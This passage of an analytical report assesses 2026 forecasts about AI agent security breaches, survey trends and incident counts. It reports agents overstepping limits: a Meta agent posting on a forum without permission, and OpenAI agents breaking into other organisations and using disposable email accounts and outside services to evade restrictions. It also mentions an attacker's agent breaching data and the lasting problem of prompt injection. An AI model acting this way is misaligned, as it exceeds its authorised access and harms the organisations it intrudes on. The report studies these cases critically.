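Forrester's *Predictions 2026* contains the most quoted forecast, that "an agentic AI deployment will cause a public breach and lead to employee dismissals." SecurityBrief New Zealand's *Forrester forecasts agentic AI breaches & quantum spending surge by 2026* (2 October 2025) describes this as the first such breach, but Forrester's own summary doesn't use the word "first".

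The forecast is about a company's own agents. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Forrester*, Forrester analyst Paddy Harrington warns that agents without proper guardrails may put speed ahead of accuracy, especially when they deal directly with customers. The forecast will come true if such an agent causes a breach in 2026 that becomes public and leads to someone losing their job. By early December, each of the best-known cases had failed to meet at least one of these conditions.

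The closest match may be an incident at Meta in March. According to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*, an employee used an agent to analyse a colleague's technical question, and the agent posted an answer on an internal forum without permission. Another employee followed the advice, which was wrong, and exposed sensitive company and user data to unauthorised engineers for about two hours. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating.

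According to Futurism's *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta*, a Meta spokesperson said that nobody had mishandled user data and that the agent had only answered a question. Whether the agent "caused" the exposure is therefore debatable. Neither article mentions a dismissal.

OpenAI had public breaches and dismissals, but they don't match the forecast. Its agents broke into other organisations' systems during internal work, not in a business deployment. It later dismissed three researchers for mishandling sensitive information. ACS's *OpenAI researchers fired after sharing ‘sensitive’ safety data* cites reports that they had given confidential material to an outside safety organisation. Someone scoring the forecast from headlines could easily link the dismissals to the breaches and count it as correct.

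In September, Spain's data protection agency disclosed a breach that Markovic (2026), in *Spain reports first data breach involving autonomous AI agent*, calls the first carried out by an autonomous agent. Townsend (2026), in *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator*, is more cautious, writing that the agent "allegedly" logged in, found a flaw and reached personal data. He calls the case a potential milestone for autonomous cyberattacks, so the agent appears to have been an attacker's rather than one a company had deployed.

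Even if Forrester's forecast clearly came true, it would be weak evidence that agents are getting harder to secure. With so many companies using agents, one public breach in a year was likely either way. The predicted dismissals depend on how employers assign blame, and Forrester itself thinks blaming individuals for such breaches would be a mistake.

### Gartner's 25%

In October 2024, Gartner (2024) forecast that by 2028, 25% of enterprise breaches "will be traced back to AI agent abuse" by outsiders and malicious insiders. It included attackers and disgruntled employees who create their own agents. In June 2026, Gartner (2026) repeated the 25% figure but applied it to breaches that come through "agent-based attack surfaces" because of poor machine identities and weak policy controls.

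These forecasts could give different results for the same year because their wording differs. A case in which an employee builds an agent to copy customer files fits the first wording better. The Salesloft Drift thefts fit the second better, because the attacker used an AI product's tokens without manipulating its model.

To test either version, investigators would have to record whether an agent was involved in each breach in a large, representative sample. Gartner doesn't give the current share of breaches that involve agents, so nobody can check whether the forecast is on track. The SpyCloud survey described earlier doesn't provide this figure either, because it doesn't separate agents from other non-human identities.

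The share of breaches that come through agents can also grow without any increase in their number. Suppose companies suffer 100 breaches in a year, ten of them through agents. If better login security then cuts the other 90 to 30, the agents' share rises from 10% to 25% (10 of 40).

### Other dated forecasts

Gartner has made several narrower predictions, including ones about attackers' speed (Gartner, 2025), the work of incident responders (Gartner, March 2026) and the cost of abuse (Gartner, *Predicts 2026*). Claims Journal (2026) covers a forecast by Experian, which helps companies respond to data breaches. The security vendors SailPoint and TrendAI have looked ahead to 2027, SailPoint in Help Net Security's *In 2027, “the agent did it” stops being an excuse* (2026) and TrendAI in IT-Online's *Security threats to look out for in 2027* (2026).

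| Forecast | Who made it | What would settle it | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2027, agents halve the time it takes to exploit exposed accounts | Gartner, March 2025 | Comparable timings of attacks before and after | Open |
| By 2028, half of incident response effort goes to incidents involving custom-built AI applications | Gartner, March 2026 | Response teams' records of their hours | Open |
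| Through 2027, abuse of task-driven agents costs four times as much as abuse of multi-agent systems | Gartner | Losses recorded separately for each kind | Open |
| Agents "may" overtake human error as the leading cause of breaches | Experian, reported in January 2026 | Nothing, since "may" can't be wrong | Untestable as worded |
| Misconfigured agents cause a multibillion-dollar supply chain disruption at a major public company | SailPoint, November 2026 | The company's accounts and an investigation of the cause | Not yet due |
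| By the end of 2027, criminal markets price hacked systems by the AI access they provide | TrendAI, December 2026 | Prices in criminal listings | Not yet due |

Gartner forecasts higher total costs for task-driven agents than for multi-agent systems, but connected agents may still be more dangerous individually, because companies may have many more task-driven agents. If they had ten times as many, each task-driven agent would cost less on average than each multi-agent system, even with a total four times as high.

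At least one forecast points to less work for security teams. Gartner also predicts that by 2028, organisations using AI effectively in their security operations will cut the number of incidents that need human attention by 30%.

TrendAI and the security vendor Fortinet both look back at their projections for 2026. Manky (2026), in *AI, trusted access, criminal services are changing the outlook for defenders*, writes that events supported Fortinet's expectation that automation and specialisation would help criminals work more efficiently. However, such a broad prediction was unlikely to be wrong, and Fortinet was assessing its own forecast.

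### What the repeated measures show

Surveys that repeat a question are better evidence of a trend than forecasts, but their results conflict. BetaNews reports that 37% of the more than 1,500 security professionals in Darktrace's 2026 survey had a formal policy for deploying AI securely, down eight percentage points from the year before. If both samples were random and about the same size, chance alone would rarely produce a drop of more than four points.

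The World Economic Forum found improvement on a similar question. The share of organisations that assess the security of AI tools before deployment rose from 37% in its 2025 survey to 64% in 2026. The 64% consists of the 40% of organisations that review their tools periodically and the 24% that assess them once.

Both results could be accurate. A company may test each new AI product but have no general policy, or it may have withdrawn a chatbot policy that didn't suit agents. The surveys also reached different people, and "formal" means little here. Half of the leaders in a SANS survey reported a formal AI governance programme, but 44% said they were still in the early stages of writing policy, and some said both.

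Darktrace's respondents seem to feel about as prepared as before. In an earlier edition, 45% lacked confidence in their organisation's readiness for AI-powered attacks, and in 2026 nearly half felt unprepared. Darktrace describes enormous progress in some areas and a standstill in others. Its summary page gives two different figures, 92% and 87%, for the share of respondents concerned about agents, so small changes in its results deserve caution.

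In 2026, more of the World Economic Forum's respondents named data leaks as their main concern about generative AI than named attackers' improving abilities, reversing the order from 2025. The share naming leaks rose from 22% to 34%, while the share naming attackers' abilities fell from 47% to 29%. This suggests growing concern about companies' own use of AI, but it doesn't show that leaks became harder to prevent.

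These measures track companies' behaviour and opinions. The clearest repeated measure of weakness in the agents themselves is a fixed attack test, and results on these tests have mostly improved, as the earlier comparison of prompt-injection tests showed. But such a test covers only one route of attack and leaves out the access companies give the model.

### More incidents, more agents or more searching?

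Reported incidents can rise for several reasons, including growth in the number of agents and better detection. According to ACS, OpenAI searched about 50 petabytes of data, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day, and has notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents. Many of those organisations might never have known about the activity without that search, and a developer that didn't search would appear to have a better record.

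Public lists of incidents also grow with media interest. One entry in such a list, Bureau of AI's *AI agent swarm reportedly bypassed MFA, stole data*, is based on a television interview. In it, a former NSA hacker said that agents had broken into an unnamed company, stolen data and encrypted its files within 14 minutes. According to the entry, nobody has independently verified the account, but a reader who only counts entries would miss that.

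Wider definitions can raise the figures even faster. IBM's *Cybersecurity trends* reports that 13% of companies had an AI-related security incident in 2025, while Economist Enterprise found in June 2026 that 98% had already had a disruptive incident involving an agent. Comparing the two doesn't show how fast incidents are increasing, because a disruptive incident may involve no security breach, as when an agent sends suppliers the wrong order forms, and the 98% isn't limited to one year. Professional Security's *AI, cyber predictions* cites Cisco's finding that 35% reported an AI-related attack, a category that includes attacks by outsiders on companies that may have no agents.

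None of these sources gives a rate per agent. To calculate one, companies would need to count their agents as well as their incidents, and many can't do so reliably. Suppose the manufacturer records 12 incidents in a year and knows of 400 agents, a rate of 3%. If it then discovers 200 more that were running all along, the rate falls to 2%, although its agents are no safer.

In April, Gartner (2026) predicted that 15% of companies' generative AI applications would have at least one major security incident a year by 2029, up from 3% in 2025. It also expects 25% to have at least five minor incidents a year by 2028, up from 9%. Gartner blames immature security practices and the spread of MCP, whose designers put ease of connection first.

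A rate per application makes it possible to separate growth in numbers from growth in risk. Suppose a group of companies had 1,000 applications in 2025 and has 3,000 in 2029:

1,000 × 3% = 30 applications with a major incident

3,000 × 15% = 450 applications with a major incident

The total rises 15-fold because the number of applications triples and the rate rises fivefold. If Gartner is right, the average application will be harder to keep safe. But the announcement doesn't explain how the firm measured the 3%, so the forecast's starting point is uncertain. An application may also do more by 2029, for example if a chatbot becomes an agent with ten connectors, so the rate per task could fall while the rate per application rises.

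Insurers could improve on this because they know how many companies they cover and what each claim costs. But they would also have to ask customers how many agents they run and use the same definition of an agent every year. Claims Journal carries a forecast from Experian, not a count of claims.

### The dispute over exaggeration

Kara Sprague, chief executive of HackerOne, thinks the industry was "perhaps naively" unaware of how hard agents would be to secure. She argues in IT Brew's *In 2026, AI dominated cybersecurity* that technology as a whole is less secure than a year earlier. Companies are quickly adding AI-written code and agents to older software already full of flaws, and attackers have the latest models to help find those flaws.

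Sprague gives no measurements, and HackerOne makes money from finding flaws. Her argument is mainly about the amount of insecure technology, which could increase even if every new agent were safer than the last. Still, her argument fits the evidence that companies find flaws faster than they fix them.

Corey Thuen, the founder of Gravwell, told IT Brew that much of the talk about AI "going rogue" is marketing. Yet he agrees that AI has strengthened attacks and social engineering, and says "we're in trouble". He is more concerned that AI providers don't give customers enough information about what the AI did. A company may see the commands an agent ran on its computers, but not the request that led to them. Gravwell sells software for analysing logs, so this concern suits its business, but investigators have described the same gap.

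The Meta incident supports Thuen, because the agent that headlines called "rogue" had posted bad advice that a person then followed. The OpenAI incidents are harder to dismiss. Hugging Face detected the intrusion into its systems before it knew whose model was responsible. ACS reports that Asymmetric Security analysed the Medicare event and found that agents created disposable email accounts and used outside web services to get around their restrictions. OpenAI apologised to Australia and faced calls for criminal charges, which a company would be unlikely to seek as marketing.

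Fortinet takes a position between the two. DQ Channels' *Fortinet cybersecurity prediction warns of AI agents and trusted access threats* reports that the company doesn't treat fully autonomous attacks as established and advises security teams to judge criminal AI services by what they can do rather than by what their sellers claim.

Gartner's Leigh McMullen thinks the argument over marketing is irrelevant, because existing technology is already good enough in the hands of skilled attackers. He is fairly optimistic about defence because CISOs can use the same tools and "have more resources". A large bank may have more resources than an amateur attacker, but participants in the Cloud Security Alliance summits repeatedly pointed out that smaller organisations face the same threats without comparable resources.

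### Attackers first, defenders later

Rich Mogull, the alliance's chief analyst, says people at the summits shared his expectation that the advantage will probably pass from attackers to defenders. He expects AI to find flaws before companies release their software, leaving attackers fewer to exploit, and to monitor systems and call in people when necessary. He doesn't know when this will happen. Though not a sceptic, he also considers some aspects of AI overhyped.

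Participants at all three summits called the next one to two years, to mid-2027 or mid-2028, critical for establishing good practices. They worried that companies would deploy agents widely before they had an inventory, suitable permissions or a way to retire old agents, and would then have to add these controls to systems already in use. They didn't predict that the difficulty would peak in that period.

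The outlook is based on the experience of hundreds of security leaders, not on measurements. It is most convincing for software flaws, where a company can track whether its backlog of unfixed flaws is shrinking. If the manufacturer fixes more flaws than are reported to it for several quarters, defenders may be gaining the advantage.

The same recovery is less certain for the company's own agents, because prompt injection has no permanent fix like the one a programmer can make to a flaw in the supplier portal. By 2028, the manufacturer could have far fewer flaws to patch and still need to limit what its payment agent can do.
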